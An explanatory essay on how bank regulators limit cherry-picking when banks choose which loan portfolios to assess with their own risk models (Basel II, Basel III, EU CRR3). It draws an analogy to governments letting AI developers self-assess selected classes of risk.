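# Cherry-picking which risks an AI developer may self-assess

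## How a firm gains by choosing which risks to assess itself

Since 2007, banks in most large economies have had two ways to calculate the financial cushion they must keep against bad loans. A bank can follow fixed rules that its regulator writes for everyone or, with the regulator's consent, use its own statistical models. It can also model some loans and leave others under the fixed rules. A bank that decides which loans to model has an obvious reason to choose those that will then need a smaller cushion, a practice bank regulators call cherry-picking.

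The problem could also arise with companies that develop advanced AI systems, if a government let them assess the dangers of their own systems and based their obligations on the result. A developer could offer its own assessment of one kind of danger, such as help with cyberattacks, but not of another, such as help with making a biological weapon. Bank regulators have been writing rules against this practice for a quarter of a century, so banking is a sensible place to start.

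### Bank capital and two ways of setting it

Most of the money a bank lends is other people's, mainly deposits. Capital is the part of its funding that can absorb losses, mainly ordinary shares and retained profits. When loans go bad, the owners of that capital lose money before any depositor does. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) explains how regulators set the minimum amount of capital. A bank multiplies each asset by a risk weight, a percentage that is higher for riskier assets, and adds up the results to get its risk-weighted assets (RWA). Its capital must be at least 8 per cent of that total. Buffers and bank-specific requirements are added on top, but the 8 per cent is enough to follow the argument.

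Under the standardised approach, the regulator supplies the weights. They depend on a few features that anyone can check, such as the type of loan, a credit rating from an outside agency or the size of a mortgage relative to the value of the home. Under the internal ratings-based (IRB) approach, the bank supplies estimates of its own: the probability that a borrower defaults within a year, the share of the loan the bank would then lose, the amount the borrower would owe by that time and, for some loans, the time left to run. A formula turns these numbers into a weight. Regulators fix the formula, so the bank's discretion lies in the inputs. (A lighter variant, the foundation approach, leaves the bank only the probability of default and takes most of the rest from the supervisor.)

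Both approaches come from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, the international body whose standards national regulators put into law. The Committee's *The Internal Ratings-Based Approach* (2001) gave two main reasons for using banks' own estimates in the calculation: requirements would track risk more closely, and banks would have a motive to keep improving their risk management.

Lenders that used their own risk models could hold much less capital against some mortgages. Benetton, Eckley and colleagues (2017) studied some 7 million British mortgages in *Specialisation in mortgage risk under Basel II*. The standardised risk weight was 35 per cent for loans up to 80 per cent of the property's value, so a £100,000 mortgage added £35,000 to risk-weighted assets and required £2,800 of capital. For loans below half the property's value, the average weight at lenders with their own models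 was about 30 percentage points lower in 2015. At that weight, roughly 5 per cent, a £100,000 mortgage required about £400 of capital.

Capital comes from shareholders, who expect a higher return than depositors do, so a lender that needs less of it can charge less interest. Benetton and colleagues estimated that each percentage point off the risk weight lowered the interest rate by about 0.01 percentage points. A 30-point gap would therefore lower the rate by 0.3 percentage points, saving around £170 a year for someone with £100,000 to repay over fifteen years. It could also move the lender up several places in the "best buy" tables that borrowers consult.

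### Using models for part of a bank

Few banks could move all their loans onto internal models at once, because the models need years of records on defaults and losses. A bank may have good records for its mortgages but sparse ones for its loans to shipping companies. Supervisors therefore accept partial use, where a bank applies the IRB approach to some exposures and the standardised approach to the rest. The share of the loan portfolio under the IRB approach is the bank's coverage ratio.

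Partial use can be temporary or permanent. In 2001 the Basel Committee intended it to be temporary. A bank that had started using internal ratings was to extend them to all its significant business within "a reasonably short period of time", following a timetable agreed with its supervisor, known as the roll-out plan. Only small, low-risk parts of its business could stay under the standardised approach permanently.

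The Basel Committee relaxed this in 2017. Its *IRB approach*, the chapter now in force, divides exposures into nine asset classes, including residential mortgages, lending to other banks and specialised lending (loans that a single project or property has to repay). A bank that models part of a class must eventually model all of it, apart from immaterial exposures, but it need not model the other eight. It still needs a roll-out plan for the class it has chosen. The bank should base that plan on what is practical and feasible, not on a wish to minimise its capital charge. Supervisors will find this hard to verify, because a bank that wants a lower charge can usually give practical reasons for its timetable.

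### The counterpart for an AI developer

AI developers have no capital requirement, so a self-assessment would have to determine some other obligation. Suppose a regulator set a default for each class of risk from new AI models. For cyber misuse, the default might be a fixed set of tests by outside experts, a list of safeguards and a wait of some weeks before release. A developer with permission to self-assess cyber misuse would instead have its tests, safeguards and delays determined by its own assessment. If it found low risk, it would have lighter duties and could release the model earlier, but if it found high risk, its duties could be heavier than the default. A developer without permission would have to follow the default, whatever it believed about its model.

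The permission corresponds to a supervisor's approval of the IRB approach, the default obligations correspond to the standardised approach, and cyber misuse corresponds to an asset class such as mortgages. The analogy is loose in at least one respect, because a bank can add up capital across all its loans, whereas a week's delay and a security measure have no common unit.

### Choosing where to assess, and shading the assessment

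People tend to conflate the complaint that firms will understate their risks (biased assessment) with the complaint that they will assess only the risks where an assessment helps them (selective adoption). Schlam and Woyand (2023) separate the two in *The rollout of internal credit risk models*, a discussion paper from Germany's central bank. They use "cherry-picking" for a bank that extends its models only to portfolios that promise lower risk-weighted assets and keeps less promising ones under the standardised approach. They call the strategic use of modelling choices "regulatory arbitrage".

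A biased assessment gives a wrong number. Schlam and Woyand review a study by Behn and colleagues, which found that banks' models significantly understated how often borrowers defaulted. The banks charged higher interest on those loans than on loans under the standardised approach, which suggests that they knew the true risk and kept it out of the regulatory estimate. A supervisor can look for such understatement by comparing predicted defaults with actual ones.

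That check is no use against selective adoption, because every estimate the bank submits may be accurate while it gains from the portfolios for which it submits none. The Basel Committee's 2001 paper described several ways a bank could do this. It could apply internal ratings only to its highly rated borrowers. It could apply them only in subsidiaries with safer loans, and book the riskier or more concentrated lending elsewhere in the group. Or it could use guarantees and credit derivatives (contracts that pass the risk of a loan to someone else) to move risky exposures from a subsidiary on the IRB approach to one on the standardised approach. The Committee also worried that a bank might choose between individual inputs, using its own estimate of how much it loses in a default and the supervisor's figure for how much the borrower will owe, if that combination gave the lower total.

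### The arithmetic of choosing

For each class of risk *i*, let *Sᵢ* be the requirement under the default, *Mᵢ* the requirement that an honest self-assessment would produce, and *cᵢ* the cost of making the assessment. A firm free to choose pays the smaller of *Sᵢ* and *Mᵢ* + *cᵢ* in each class, so its total is

Σ min(*Sᵢ*, *Mᵢ* + *cᵢ*).

This can never exceed the total under the default, Σ*Sᵢ*, or the total under full self-assessment, Σ(*Mᵢ* + *cᵢ*). Freedom to choose is at worst worth nothing to the firm. It is worth most when the default is far too high for some of the firm's risks and far too low for others. (All the quantities have to be in one unit. For a bank, strictly, that is the yearly cost of holding the required capital, since a bank does not use up capital by holding it.)

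A bank might have separate portfolios of home loans, car loans and loans to property developers. The standardised approach requires 100 in capital for each. If the bank models the risks honestly, it gets 60 for the home loans, 95 for the car loans and 150 for the property developer loans. The table shows what the bank pays if assessment is free and if each assessment costs 10.

| Portfolio | Default (S) | Honest self-assessment (M) | Bank chooses, c = 0 | Bank chooses, c = 10 |
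|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home loans | 100 | 60 | 60 | 70 |
| Car loans | 100 | 95 | 95 | 100 |
| Developer loans | 100 | 150 | 100 | 100 |
| Total | 300 | 305 | 255 | 270 |

With free assessment, the bank models the home and car loans and leaves the developer loans on the default. Its requirement is 255, compared with 305 under full self-assessment and 300 under the default alone. If the honest models are also accurate, so that *M* is what each portfolio needs, the bank is 50 short. The entire shortfall is in the developer loans, even though every estimate the bank submitted was honest.

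The requirement for the developer loans is still 100, as it was under the default, so selection did not make those loans any less safe. It removed the surplus on the other loans. The default required 40 too much for the home loans and 5 too much for the car loans. Because a bank's capital is one pool that can meet losses from any loan, that extra 45 was also available to cover losses on the developer loans. The default's errors mostly cancelled out, so a bank that used it for every loan would hold 300 against a need of 305, but this bank's choice removed only the overestimates.

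Making the bank's models honest would achieve little in this example. Suppose the bank dishonestly lowered its estimate for the developers from 150 to 90. It would then use its models for all three portfolios and hold 60 + 95 + 90 = 245, which is 60 less than the true need. If the supervisor detected this and made every estimate honest, but still let the bank choose which portfolios to model, the bank would withdraw the developer loans from its models and hold 255. That is only 10 more than it held when it cheated, and still 50 less than the true need.

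The cost of assessment affects which portfolios are worth modelling. If each model costs 10, the bank still gains by modelling the home loans, since 60 + 10 is well under the default of 100. Modelling the car loans would bring their total to 95 + 10 = 105, so the bank returns them to the default. The loans to developers stay on the default. The bank's total is then 270, made up of 260 in capital requirements and 10 for the home-loan model.

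Schlam and Woyand cite an industry estimate that moving fully to internal models costs a large bank up to five basis points of its assets, or £50 million for a bank with £100 billion. Much of that pays for consultants and computer systems, and presumably does not shrink in proportion for a smaller bank, whereas the saving, *S* − *M*, grows with the size of the portfolio. Large banks will therefore model more of their lending than small ones even if neither is trying to game the rules. Consistent with this, Benetton and colleagues describe the decision to adopt the IRB approach as mainly a matter of size.

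In the last column of the table, the car loans and the developer loans look the same to the supervisor, because the bank uses no model for either and each carries a requirement of 100. The car loans have no model because one would not repay its cost, while the developer loans have none because one would show that they need 50% more capital. The bank may well know this, having run a rough model before deciding whether to ask for permission. A low coverage ratio by itself is therefore weak evidence of selective adoption.

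### When selection does no harm

The car loans also show that a portfolio can stay on the default without harm, since they need 95 and have 100. Selection does no harm if the default is at least as strict as the true risk requires in every class left on it. The regulator then loses some surplus where the firm assesses itself, but no class ends up with less than it needs. This assumes that the firm's own assessments are honest and sound. Bias in those assessments is a separate problem.

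To protect itself against a firm that is free to choose which risks it assesses, a regulator needs a default that is strict enough in every class. If the default is too lenient in some class, so that *S* is less than *M*, then *S* is also less than *M* + *c*, and the firm will leave that class on the default.

The regulator also cannot count on generous defaults in some of the remaining classes to make up for lenient ones in others. A firm leaves a class on the default only when *S* is no more than *M* + *c*, so the surplus in that class is at most *c*. In the example with a cost of 10, the surplus on the car loans is 5, against a shortfall of 50 on the developers. Cheap assessment improves accuracy in the classes that a firm assesses, but it also leaves almost no surplus in the classes that the firm does not assess.

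A default set for the average firm fails the condition almost by definition. Suppose three banks make the same type of loan and truly need 60, 100 and 140 in capital. If the regulator sets the default at 100 and all three use it, the total is exactly right. Once banks may choose, the safest one moves to its own model and holds 60. The other two keep the default, so the total falls to 260 against a need of 300, and the riskiest bank is 40 short. The default is now too low for the two banks still using it, which need 120 on average. If the regulator raises it to 120, the middle bank leaves as well. This stops only when the default reaches 140, the amount the riskiest bank needs. Insurers call this adverse selection.

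A default that strict penalizes firms that are safe but cannot afford to prove it, typically small banks with low-risk mortgages. Regulators under pressure to be fair to small banks therefore have a reason to keep the default near the average, which leaves room for large banks to choose which risks to assess themselves.

British mortgage rules had errors in both directions. The Bank of England's *Mind the (smaller) gap* (2023) compared standardised and modelled risk weights using 2021 data. For owner-occupiers who had borrowed less than half the value of their home, the standardised weight was around 5.5 times the average modelled one. For landlords who had borrowed more than 80 per cent, the standardised weight was lower than the modelled one. A bank able to split its mortgages by size of loan would model the first group and use the standardised weight for the second. Current Basel rules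 prevent this by treating residential mortgages as one class, so the width of the classes matters a good deal. If the home, car and developer loans in the example all belonged to a single class, the bank could choose only between 300 and 305, because it would have to use the same approach for all three.

Sorting can also happen between banks. Benetton and colleagues studied British lenders' move from a uniform risk weight on all mortgages to either internal models or the standardised approach. They found that lenders with internal models raised the share of smaller, safer mortgages in their portfolios by 11 percentage points more than lenders on the standardised approach did. High-risk mortgages became concentrated at the lenders whose capital requirements responded least to risk. This could happen without any bank choosing among its own portfolios, so it isn't strictly evidence of selective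 adoption, but it results from the same flaw in a flat default.

Another example is credit lines to households that a bank can cancel at any time. The standardised approach treats 10 per cent of the unused part of such a line as if the customer had already borrowed it. Banks with internal models used a substantially higher figure, and their capital requirements for similar exposures were on average 23 per cent higher, according to the *Pillar 2A review* (2026) by the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks. In the notation above, *S* is roughly 100 and *M* is roughly 123, so a bank free to choose would not volunteer to model this class.

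In response, the Authority will raise *S* from January 2027 by adding to the capital requirement of banks that use the standardised approach for these credit lines, unless a bank has robust evidence that a lower figure is adequate. The British framework already allows such additions, called Pillar 2A. The Bank of England gives the example of a lender with heavy exposure to sub-prime mortgages (loans to people with poor credit records), which may face far more defaults than the standardised weights reflect. The standardised approach is about to become more sensitive to risk, but the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Pillar 2A review* (2025) predicted that it would still miss some risks specific to individual firms.

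Additions of this kind can restore the no-harm condition one bank at a time, but only where the supervisor knows that the default is too low. The Authority knew this about the credit lines because other banks had modelled the same business and it could compare the results. If every bank had kept these credit lines on the standardised approach, the Authority could not have made that comparison. Even with a comparison, the supervisor must use some judgement, because a higher modelled figure does not prove that the standardised figure is wrong, and the Authority itself holds that modelled weights are not always a suitable benchmark.

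### The value of choosing when

A roll-out plan that ends in full coverage removes a bank's choice of which portfolios to model, but the bank can still choose the order. Suppose the earlier bank with three portfolios has no assessment costs and moves one portfolio to its models at the start of each year. If it starts with the home loans and ends with the developers, it needs 260 units of capital in the first year, 255 in the second and 305 from the third year on. In the opposite order, it needs 350, then 345, then 305. Both orders satisfy the plan, but the first requires 90 fewer units in each of the first two years, a total saving of 180 units of capital, each held for a year.

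Schlam and Woyand similarly suppose that banks choose the sequence and timing of their roll-out strategically, and their finding that the earliest steps brought the largest reductions fits this. The bank also gains from delay. Each further year it puts off the developer loans saves it 50 and spreads the cost of building models over a longer period, and it can usually point to missing data or an unfinished computer system as the reason. If the deadline keeps moving, temporary partial use becomes permanent without anyone having decided that it should.

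A bank would gain still more from timing if it could return to the standardised approach after adopting its own model. Modelled requirements can rise in bad times and fall in good ones, while a standardised weight stays the same. Suppose a portfolio needs 80 units of capital in good years and 120 in bad years, with equal numbers of each, and the standardised requirement is always 100. Either approach averages 100 if the bank sticks to it. A bank that used its model in good years and the standardised approach in bad ones would average 90, and it would be 20 short in the years when borrowers are most likely to default. The Basel Committee prevents most of this by allowing a bank that has adopted the internal ratings-based (IRB) approach for an asset class to return to the standardised approach only with its supervisor's approval and in extraordinary circumstances, such as the sale of a large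 part of its business in that class.

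## The case for assessing every risk or none

A regulator can stop a bank from choosing which portfolios to model by requiring it to model all of them or none. The Basel Committee adopted this principle in 2004 in Basel II, its second international agreement on bank capital. A bank that asks to use its own models is claiming that it can measure its risks better than a general rule can. If it wants to use the general rule for the loans where its models give a higher figure, the supervisor has good reason to doubt that the bank believes its own claim.

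Under this rule, the bank with home, car and developer loans can only compare totals, which are 305 with models and 300 without. If modelling is free, it stays on the standardised approach and holds 300, which is 5 short of its true need, instead of holding 255 and being 50 short. In the earlier notation, it pays min(Σ*Sᵢ*, Σ(*Mᵢ* + *cᵢ*)). It takes the minimum once for the whole bank rather than for each portfolio, so the surplus on the home loans still helps cover the gap on the developer loans.

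The drawback for the regulator is that the bank in the example now models nothing. Some selection also remains between banks, because those with safe loans overall will adopt models and those with risky loans overall will not. But most banks hold a mixture, so they gain less from choosing one approach for all their loans than from choosing portfolio by portfolio.

The European Banking Authority, which writes detailed rules for the EU's bank supervisors, makes a more technical argument in its *Draft regulatory technical standards on the sequential implementation of the IRB Approach* (2014). Regulators calibrated the IRB approach assuming that a bank would use it for all its exposures, apart from a few listed exceptions, and calibrated the standardised approach separately. Each may give a sensible total for a whole bank, but regulators didn't design them for a bank that takes some weights from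 one and some from the other.

Wider use of models may also make banks better at managing risk. Schlam and Woyand found that as banks extended their models, their loan quality improved and they provided for bad loans more accurately. They call the evidence tentative, and well-run banks may simply be better at both extending models and managing risk.

### The compromise in Basel II

The Basel Committee feared in 2001 that a bank could use partial adoption to minimise its capital, but it did not require full adoption from the start. It explained why when discussing the inputs to the capital formula. Requiring a bank to estimate every input before it could use any of them would prevent cherry-picking between inputs, but the hurdle might be so high that banks would give up on improving their risk management. The Committee settled on letting a bank start with one input and expecting it to add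 the others within a reasonably short period.

The Committee made the same compromise for portfolios. The Bank for International Settlements, which hosts the Committee, published the final text in June 2004. That text kept the phased roll-out the Committee had proposed in 2001.

If its national supervisor set an entry threshold, a bank first needed approved models for enough of its lending to pass it. Otherwise, it could start with a single favourable portfolio. Its roll-out plan then set a deadline for reaching an exit threshold, the level of coverage at which the supervisor treated the roll-out as complete. Only a small, low-risk remainder could stay on the standardised approach permanently, and the supervisor could still ask for extra capital against it.

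Under Basel II, supervisors were also to ignore any saving during the roll-out from transfers within a group that were designed to produce it. Suppose the bank's developer loans need 150 under its own model, and it sells them to a sister company that still uses the standardised approach, where they need only 100. The group would still need 150. The rule for shareholdings was stricter. A bank that modelled any of its lending to companies, banks, governments or households had to move its shareholdings to the IRB approach at the same time, unless they were immaterial. The simplest IRB method gave listed shares a risk weight of 300 per cent and other shares 400 per cent, so few banks would have chosen to move them. National supervisors could, however, exempt existing shareholdings for up to ten years.

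### National thresholds and deadlines

The Committee never defined "a reasonably short period" or gave percentages, so national supervisors had to set both. In Germany, according to Schlam and Woyand, the entry threshold was around 50 per cent and banks had around five years to finish. The exit threshold in the German solvency rules was 92 per cent, so at most 8 per cent of the relevant exposures could stay on the standardised approach permanently. In 2014 the EBA proposed the same two thresholds for the whole EU but left the deadline to national supervisors.

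Suppose the bank with three portfolios, all equal in size, enters the German system, and modelling is free. Its home and car loans give it two-thirds coverage, which is enough to start, and it holds 255 for five years. Then it has to model the developer loans and hold 305. The entry threshold lets it start with the two portfolios that suit it, so only the deadline and the exit threshold make it model the third. Joining is still a good deal for the bank. Compared with staying on the standardised approach, it holds 45 less each year for five years and then 5 more each year, so the gain would take another 45 years to disappear. The bank would do even better if it returned to the standardised approach in year six, but Basel II already restricted going back.

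The 8 per cent limit can itself let a bank exclude too much risk. The EBA proposed to measure it by both exposure size and risk-weighted assets, so that a bank could not leave out a small but very risky portfolio. But an excluded portfolio's risk-weighted assets come from the standardised approach, which may set the risk weight too low. For example, a larger bank's modelled loans might require 1,150 in capital, while its developer loans require 100 under the standardised approach but truly need 150. The developer loans are then 8 per cent of the measured total and 11.5 per cent of the true one, so they pass the test only because the standardised approach understates their risk. To correct this, the EBA discussed measuring excluded loans with the bank's own unapproved estimates where those were good enough.

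Britain set a shorter timetable. Within three years of first using models, a bank had to have no more than 15 per cent of its portfolio on the standardised approach.

American supervisors dropped the phases. Schlam and Woyand describe them as forcing banks to move all loan portfolios at the same time, so that coverage was either 0 or 100 per cent, although the Federal Reserve did let a bank exclude business lines, portfolios or exposures that were immaterial in the aggregate. Adding them up matters because a bank could otherwise exclude a large part of its lending in small pieces. An American bank also wrote an implementation plan with measurable milestones and a target date, but it got no reduction in capital for completing half of it. The bank in the example would hold either 305 or 300 from the start, and never 255.

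Some regulators adopted the principle without any numbers. The Central Bank of Bahrain's *Adoption of the IRB Approach Across Asset Classes* (2008) repeats the Basel II wording almost line for line and sets no percentage or date.

### How the rule fared

Not every bank kept to the British limit. The IMF's *United Kingdom* (2011), a review of British bank supervision that Schlam and Woyand quote, reports coverage of 67 to 89 per cent at the major banks. A bank that started using the IRB approach when Britain adopted it in 2007 should have reached 85 per cent in 2010, but at least one major bank was 18 points short.

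The banks' motives are not clear from these figures. A bank that started later than 2007 might still have been within its three years, and the IMF called the 15 per cent limit the "initial" policy, which suggests that the supervisor had relaxed it. Still, four years after Britain adopted the approach, a major bank could keep a third of its portfolio outside its models. Schlam and Woyand found slow roll-outs in other countries too.

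EU legislators made a permanent exception for lending to EU governments, a large asset class. The Basel Committee's draft accord of 2001 would have let a national supervisor give a risk weight of zero, under the standardised approach, to claims on its own government in its own currency. EU law let a bank use its own models for mortgages and company loans while permanently keeping member states' bonds on the standardised approach and holding no capital against them.

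The exemption could save a bank a lot of capital. Under the Basel II formula, with the standard assumptions of the foundation approach, a government with a 1 in 1,000 chance of defaulting within a year gets a risk weight of about 30 per cent, so a bank would need about €24 million of capital for €1 billion of its bonds. If the chance is 1 in 100, the weight is about 92 per cent and the capital about €74 million. With the exemption, the bank needs no capital in either case. The exemption helped most with the bonds of weaker governments, because Basel II set no minimum default probability for governments and a bank's model could produce a weight close to zero for the safest ones anyway.

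The EBA's draft left the exempt bonds out of the total when calculating coverage, so they did not count towards the 8 per cent allowance either. A bank with €200 billion of exempt bonds and €800 billion of other exposures could reach 92 per cent coverage by modelling €736 billion, which is less than 74 per cent of all its exposures.

Governments rarely default and there are few of them, so a bank has little data for modelling their risk, as the EBA pointed out. That is a reasonable argument against using a model, but it doesn't justify a risk weight of zero.

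The Basel Committee checks whether its members' laws match its standards, and it twice marked the EU down on this part of the rules. For its *Basel III regulatory consistency assessment (Level 2)* (2012), experts from outside the EU graded 14 components of the draft EU law. They rated 12 compliant or largely compliant, and rated the IRB approach and the definition of capital "materially non-compliant", a grade for differences that could materially affect financial stability or fair competition between countries. In the *Financial Times*, Barker and Masters (2012) highlighted a loophole that let many big banks assume their government bonds were risk-free.

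The team asked 33 banks to calculate their capital ratios under both the Basel rules and the EU draft, and 13 sent substantially complete figures. The EU rules overstated the ratio of top-quality capital by up to half a percentage point at ten of these banks and by more than a full point at the other three. Those gaps reflect every departure from Basel, including the looser definition of capital, so the share due to government bonds is unknown. The team also warned that the gaps could widen as banks arranged their business to suit the EU rules.

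The EU kept the exemption in the final law, which took effect in January 2014. That December, the Basel Committee's *Assessment of Basel capital regulations in the European Union* (2014) covered the nine member states that belong to the Committee. Of 14 components, it graded only the IRB approach materially non-compliant, according to a summary by the law firm Freshfields on beSpacific. By then the Committee had found seven other jurisdictions compliant, including Japan, Switzerland and China, according to *The European Union is the global laggard on Basel III*, by the Brussels think tank Bruegel. The European Commission's *Statement On Basel Regulatory Consistency Assessment Of Basel III implementation* (2014) argued in the EU's defence that it applied standards designed for large international banks to all 8,000 of its banks. That was ambitious, but it does not explain why the largest banks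 needed an exemption.

### Cost, poor models and missed deadlines

One objection to full use is its cost. If each model costs 10, modelling everything would bring the example bank's total to 305 + 30 = 335, so the bank stays on the standardised approach at 300. It therefore never models its home loans, even though a model costing 10 would have lowered its requirement by 40.

This objection is weaker than it looks for large banks. The industry estimates that a full roll-out costs them up to five basis points (0.05 per cent) of assets, while models lowered annual interest rates on the safest British mortgages by about 30 basis points. If the lower rate reflects the lender's own saving, a bank with a sixth of its assets in such mortgages could recover the whole cost in about a year. A small bank has no such saving to offset the cost, and the exemption for immaterial portfolios does not cover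 its large ones. Banks may also delay because of cost, without any wish to cherry-pick. Schlam and Woyand found that annual costs grew more slowly at banks with slow roll-outs.

The objection about poor models is more serious. Some loans default so rarely that a bank cannot estimate the risk, and a bank that has to model them anyway will produce a number based on little data. The Basel Committee later made this point itself, explaining in a passage in Banking Day's *Basel Committee to limit use of IRB* that a bank needs more observations for a reliable estimate when default is less likely.

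A bank that has lent to 200 large companies and has five years of records, the minimum that Basel II normally required, has 1,000 company-years of data. If the true chance of default is 0.1 per cent a year, the bank should expect one default, but it has a 37 per cent chance of seeing none (assuming defaults are independent, which is generous). If it sees none, the true figure could easily be 0.03 per cent, but it could also be 0.25 per cent, which would still give an 8 per cent chance of no defaults. Over that range the risk weight runs from about 14 to 49 per cent. The bank has to pick a number, and it would prefer a low one. In a case like this, the full-use rule replaces selective adoption with biased assessment, and the supervisor has too few defaults to prove the bias.

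Basel II partly solved this problem. For project finance and some property lending, a bank without adequate estimates could sort its loans into five categories defined by supervisors, with fixed risk weights of 70 to 250 per cent for loans not in default. The loans stayed within the IRB approach, but the bank did not have to model them, and it could not use a more lenient fallback. A regulator can therefore require full use without requiring a full model for every risk, provided that it decides what replaces the missing models. Supervisors then have to develop sound categories for each hard case, which takes a lot of work.

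Deadlines are the weakest part of the scheme. The EBA's draft listed acceptable reasons for putting a portfolio later in the plan, including missing data, limited operational capacity and a lack of experience. The bank knows far more about these than its supervisor does, and a bank that puts off modelling a portfolio will go on lacking experience with it. A bank that had not followed its plan could write another one, because the draft referred supervisors dealing with a breach of the conditions to a general provision. That provision allows a temporary breach if the bank presents a plan for returning to compliance and carries it out in an agreed period.

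The supervisor could threaten to withdraw permission altogether. For the bank in the example, that would raise the requirement from 255 to 300, possibly when the bank was already weak, and would discard sound models for home and car loans because another model was missing. Supervisors will hesitate to do this, and banks know it. A smaller penalty would be more credible. The supervisor could raise the capital requirement for each late portfolio until the bank gained nothing by delaying, although this would require a rough estimate of a risk that the bank had not yet modelled.

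Defenders of full use can also point to the American version, in which a bank gains nothing until it has finished switching to models and so has a strong reason to hurry. But this version may also slow adoption. Of the 25 large American banks in Schlam and Woyand's sample that were on the standardised approach in 2007, 12 had permission to use models by 2016, though some of the others may never have wanted it.

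Under full use, an AI developer that wanted to assess any of its own risks would have to assess all of them. A developer that wanted its own assessment to determine its duties on cyber misuse would also have to assess help with biological weapons, loss of human control over the system and every other risk class on the regulator's list. Wherever its assessment came out worse than the default, it would have to accept heavier duties. The regulator could let it begin with part of the list, but would have to name the classes, because nobody can say what 50 per cent of a developer's risk is. The deadline for assessing the rest would have to be set in months or model releases, since a five-year roll-out would outlast several generations of models. A class could stay on the default permanently only if the harm was both unlikely and limited, which is harder to establish than the size of a loan book.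 A developer could not return a class to the default after getting an unwelcome result for a new model.

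## The case for letting firms choose by class of risk

In December 2017 the Basel Committee stopped expecting banks to extend their models to all their lending. A bank may now adopt models for one class of loans and leave the others on the standardised approach permanently. The argument for this starts with loans that rarely default, which the old approach handled worst. A bank that has to model them will spend a lot of money on an estimate nobody can trust, and would do better to spend it on modelling loans for which it has data.

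EU legislators adopted the new approach in *Regulation (EU) 2024/1623 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called CRR3. They explained that the financial crisis of 2008–2009 had shown that some banks used models on portfolios with too little data, which made the results unreliable.

The EBA had come to a similar view earlier, after trying to make full use workable. Consultation on its draft standards, with their thresholds of 50 and 92 per cent, closed in September 2014, and the project's web page, *Regulatory technical standards on the permanent and temporary use of IRB approach* (2014), lists no final version. The EBA's chairperson, Andrea Enria, told the European Commission in a letter, *Request for revised deadlines in the Capital Requirements Regulation* (2015), that the EBA had stopped work on them. Forcing banks to build models would be costly and, for supervisors,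 counterproductive, especially for loans that rarely default. The Basel Committee was also discussing limits on models for some classes, so a bank could have spent years on a model and then had to scrap it.

The EBA's *Policy Advice on the Basel III Reforms* (2019) makes the fullest case. The EBA still wanted banks to use models, because using them requires better data and sounder policies for lending and recovering bad loans. But models are expensive to build and maintain. If banks could choose which classes to model, they would concentrate on portfolios where they had enough data and knew the risks.

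The bank with home, car and developer loans shows the attraction. If each model costs 10, full use leaves it on the standardised approach with no models at all. If it can choose by class, it models its home loans, and its supervisor gets a tested estimate for a third of the requirement. Neisen and Schulte-Mattler make this case in *Revised partial use* (2019), arguing that flexibility and lower costs could revive the IRB approach and improve risk management. (Neisen leads the work on these reforms at PwC, which advises banks on them.)

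The drawback is that the bank's capital requirement falls from 300 to 260, when it actually needs 305. A defender of choice can answer that the surplus on the home loans was an error. If developer loans need more capital, the regulator should raise their standardised weight, not rely on excess capital for mortgages to make up the difference. The EBA thought the 2017 reforms had made the standardised approach risk-sensitive enough to be a reliable alternative to models. European Union legislators also replaced the old treatment of speculative property finance, which they considered to require too much capital for some loans and too little for others.

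That answer holds only if the default is strict enough in every class where a bank keeps it. The EBA's discussion paper *Simplification and assessment of the credit risk framework* (2026) accepts that any framework involves some averaging, so a bank whose loans are riskier than the average for their class still gains by not modelling them.

### What a bank must do once it has chosen a class

The nine classes in the current Basel Committee standard, at paragraph CRE30.45, are:

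- governments
- banks
- companies
- specialised lending
- invoices and similar claims on companies, bought from other firms
- credit cards and other revolving credit to individuals
- residential mortgages
- other retail lending
- purchased claims on retail customers

With nine classes, a bank can combine models and standard rules in 512 ways, compared with two under strict full use. The three portfolios in the example would normally fall into separate classes, because home loans are residential mortgages, car loans are other retail lending and loans to developers are usually specialised lending. The bank can therefore make the choice that full use prevented.

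Within a class, a bank has much less freedom, since it must eventually model all the loans. It may not be able to do this everywhere at once, so paragraphs 30.46 and 30.47 let it start in one business unit and move on to others, or start with its own default probabilities and add further estimates later. But a unit that begins to model its mortgages must include all of them, so it cannot begin with only the safest borrowers.

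The bank must agree a plan for each chosen class with its supervisor. Under paragraph 30.48, feasibility should drive the plan, which should be "not motivated by a desire to adopt an approach that minimises its capital charge". As under Basel II, supervisors must deny any capital saving during the roll-out from transfers within the group, including asset sales and cross-guarantees, that are designed to reduce the capital charge. Paragraph 30.49 keeps the exemption for small, low-risk exposures but applies it within each class.

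The plan covers "to what extent and when" the bank will use models within the class it has chosen. The paragraph does not require a plan for the other eight classes, so a bank can have a sound timetable for its mortgages without explaining why it left out its developer loans. In 2019 the EBA interpreted the principle more broadly, holding that a wish to minimise capital should not motivate any decision about where to use models, including a bank's first application.

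Choice by class can also give a bank a reason to arrange its business around the boundaries between classes. A loan to a small business can count as retail if the banking group's total exposure to that business is below €1 million and the bank manages the loan as one of a pool. A bank that models retail but not company lending may then manage more or fewer of its small-business loans in pools, depending on which approach requires less capital. The Basel Committee requires banks to show that they assign loans to classes appropriately and consistently over time. This makes it difficult to switch back and forth, but a bank can still take the boundary into account when it first sets up its lending.

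### The European Union's version

Under Article 148 of CRR3, a bank with permission to use the IRB approach must apply it to at least one class. The European Union divides lending more finely than Basel does, with separate classes for regional governments and public bodies. For each class the bank chooses, the supervisor sets a deadline for covering all of it, and conditions to stop the bank from using the phasing selectively to reduce its requirements. These conditions refer to types of loans and business units that the bank has yet to include, so on the most natural reading they limit the order of the roll-out within a class, not the choice of class.

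Under Article 150, shareholdings and every class the bank has no permission to model must stay on the standardised approach. Neither article requires the bank to explain why it hasn't applied for permission, whereas Britain tests a bank's reasons for what it leaves out. Within a modelled class, the bank can leave out types of exposure that are immaterial in size and perceived risk, if its supervisor agrees.

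The article also keeps a version of the old exemption for government bonds, so a bank that models its lending to other governments can leave out zero-risk-weight bonds of EU member states. The exemption matters less now that a bank can leave its whole government class on the standardised approach. On this point the 2017 standard moved much closer to the EU rules that the Basel Committee had earlier marked down.

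Legislators also had to decide what to do about banks that had already modelled more than the new rules required. The EBA recommended treating the reforms as an extraordinary circumstance, so that these banks could ask to return some classes to the standardised approach. Otherwise, banks that had followed the old rule would have been denied the choice of classes open to banks that had never used models. The European Union created a simplified procedure for such requests during a transitional period. Supervisors can refuse a request that amounts to regulatory arbitrage, but not solely because it would lower the requirement.

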